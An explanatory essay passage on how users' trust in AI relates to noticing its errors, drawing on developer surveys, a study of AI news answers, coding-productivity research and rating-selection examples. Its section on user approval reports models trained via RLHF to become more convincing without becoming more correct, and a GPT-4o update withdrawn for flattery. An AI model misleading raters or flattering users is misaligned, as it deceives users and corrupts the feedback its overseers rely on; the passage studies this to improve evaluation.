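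@IT's *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026), a Japanese news article, reports on a survey of more than 1,100 developers by Sonar, which sells software for checking code. In the survey, 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project. At least 48% of the developers therefore lacked full trust in the code but did not always check it.

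Sonar's results show that doubts about an aid don't always lead people to check it, as in Pyae's survey of chatbot users, where trust and double-checking were almost unrelated. But "not fully trusting" AI can include having only slight doubts. A developer who thinks AI is right 99% of the time may sensibly skip checking a script she will use once. Sonar also has a commercial interest in showing that developers check too little.

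Experienced developers tend to judge AI's work more harshly. In a JetBrains survey of 28,945 developers, 60% of those with one or two years' experience thought AI's solutions were slightly or clearly better than their own, compared with 47% of those with at least 16 years' experience, according to IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察*, a Chinese news report. This could be because experts catch more errors. But respondents were comparing AI's work with their own, so the gap could also arise simply because experts write better code.

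The pattern differs between ratings. The Decoder reports that 20% of veteran developers highly distrusted AI in the 2025 Stack Overflow survey, and that strong distrust grew with experience. Yet 61% of professionals felt positive about AI tools, compared with 53% of beginners. Professionals may notice more errors, which would lower their trust, but still like AI more because they have more work that it can speed up.

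### AI answers about the news

People who ask an AI assistant about the news have fewer ways to discover an error than programmers do. In the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to Advanced Television's *Study* (2025), 45% of the answers misrepresented the news. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing.

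The BBC published a separate survey of the British public at the same time. It covered 2,000 people, according to Press Gazette's *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong*. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that just over a third of adults, and almost half of those under 35, trusted AI to produce accurate summaries.

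Neither study compares people who notice errors with people who miss them. Journalists judged the answers and members of the public rated their trust, so the studies don't show which members of the public would have spotted the problems. The two figures also can't establish overtrust, because two thirds of adults did not say they trusted AI summaries, and those who did may have used assistants mainly for topics on which the answers were better.

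The BBC survey also found that people who see an error in an AI news summary blame the news provider as well as the AI company, even when the AI made the mistake. When an assistant misquotes the BBC, the assistant and the BBC may therefore share the loss of trust. The experiments with simulated aids could not show this, because their participants had no other organisation to blame.

### Accepted suggestions and perceived productivity

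Companies can also compare what people say about an aid with records of what they did. In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Ziegler and colleagues (2022) asked users of GitHub Copilot, which suggests code while a programmer types, how productive the tool made them and matched their answers to usage data. Users who accepted a larger share of the suggestions felt more productive, but the correlation was modest (about .24).

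How often programmers accepted suggestions predicted their survey answers better than how much of the accepted code remained some minutes later. If their opinions depended mainly on the errors they found, suggestions they soon deleted should have lowered those opinions, making the amount of surviving code the better predictor. But a programmer can accept a suggestion as a rough draft, rewrite most of it and still save time. Ziegler and colleagues also didn't check whether the code was correct, so the accepted suggestions include good advice as well as missed errors.

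Missed errors could make a programmer feel more productive than she is. In an invented example, two programmers each accept ten suggestions, two of them faulty. A good suggestion saves ten minutes. An error takes up five minutes if the programmer catches it at once, or an hour later on if she misses it. The programmer who catches both errors saves 80 − 10 = 70 minutes. The one who misses both believes she has saved 100 minutes but actually loses 120 − 80 = 40. If the bugs surface months later in a colleague's work, she may never connect them with the tool.

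People can also notice an aid's errors and still misjudge how much it helps them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker and colleagues randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks by 16 experienced programmers. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. They had not accepted the AI's output uncritically, since they used fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Newer tools may well save such programmers time.

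### When user approval trains the model

Developers also use ratings to train AI models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. The developer adjusts the first model so that its answers receive higher predicted ratings. If people approve every answer in which they notice no error, training rewards a wrong answer that looks right as much as a correct one.

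If 80% of a model's answers are correct, and raters catch half of its errors and never reject a correct answer, the formula for perceived accuracy gives an approval rate of 90%. Training can raise this rate to 92% by making 84% of the answers correct. It can also do so without improving accuracy, by making errors harder to notice so that raters catch only 40% of them, and the ratings would be the same in both cases.

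In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models with rewards that stood in for human approval. They then gave people a few minutes to judge whether the models' answers to programming problems and questions about long texts were correct. After training, the answers were more convincing to people but no more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers that people approved rose by about 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programming problems.

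This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the same kind of rater judged models from before and after the training. But it is evidence about approval of particular answers, not trust in the model as a whole. The time limit also matters, because raters with an hour and a way to test the code would presumably catch more errors, making it harder for training to raise approval in this way.

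*Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, which OpenAI withdrew within days because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. The training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited such flattery. It also acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

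Ratings had also misled OpenAI before the launch. Users who tried the new version in a limited test seemed to like it, while some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. The case is weaker evidence about missed errors than the experiment by Wen and colleagues, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and users may enjoy flattery even when they recognise it.

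In *Who's in charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger set of real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They looked for exchanges that could leave users less able to think or act for themselves, for example by confirming a false belief or making a personal decision for them. Users gave these conversations higher approval ratings than others. Only some users rate their conversations, and they may differ from those who don't, but developers who train on ratings also have data only from users who chose to rate.

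A thumbs-down is still useful, since it usually means that something went wrong. The lack of one is much less informative, because users can't report an error they haven't noticed. Ratings from the lay readers who accepted most of GPT-3's low-accuracy medical answers, for instance, would have done little to help developers reduce such answers. Developers therefore need some answers checked by people or tests that can catch what ordinary users miss.

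### Who is left to give ratings

Ratings from everyday use come from people who are still using the aid. If those who catch its errors are more likely to stop using it, the average rating rises even though the aid has not improved.

Suppose 1,000 people try a chatbot. Half catch most of its errors and rate it 3 out of 5 on average, and the other half miss most of its errors and rate it 4 on average. Then 40% of the people who catch most errors and 10% of those who miss most stop using it. In both groups, the people who stop had rated it 2 on average.

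| | All 1,000 people | The 750 who stay |
|---|---|---|
| Share who catch most errors | 50% | 40% |
| Average rating from people who catch errors | 3.00 | 3.67 |
| Average rating from people who miss errors | 4.00 | 4.22 |
| Average rating overall | 3.50 | 4.00 |

The average rises by half a point, and the gap between the two groups shrinks from 1.00 to 0.56, because the most dissatisfied users who caught errors have stopped using the aid. A survey of current users could therefore find a weak relation, or none, even if the relation was strong among everyone who tried the aid. Comparing everyday ratings with those from experiments is risky for this reason, since people in experiments usually can't switch to another tool halfway through.

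In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 62% of all respondents viewed AI at least somewhat positively, compared with 71% of those who used it daily. This difference is consistent with selection, since people who like AI may use it more and people who dislike it may have given it up, but using AI more may also lead people to like it.

The survey is also more likely to reach frequent users of Stack Overflow, as Our World in Data points out. Many respondents said they now visited the site less for simple questions, while 16% said they visited more often to check the sources of AI answers. Programmers who accept what a chatbot tells them have less reason to visit. The survey may therefore overrepresent people who check AI's work, which would make programmers as a whole seem warier of AI than they are.

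Many employees can't stop using an AI tool, however. In Atlassian's survey, 41% of developers said they sometimes used AI more than necessary because they felt it was expected of them, and 60% said their organisation treated AI use as a sign of productivity. Heavy use at work is therefore a poor measure of trust. But when an employer requires everyone to use the same assistant, the people who catch its errors stay in the data. Ratings from such workplaces would therefore be a better test of the laboratory pattern than ratings from people who chose the tool themselves.
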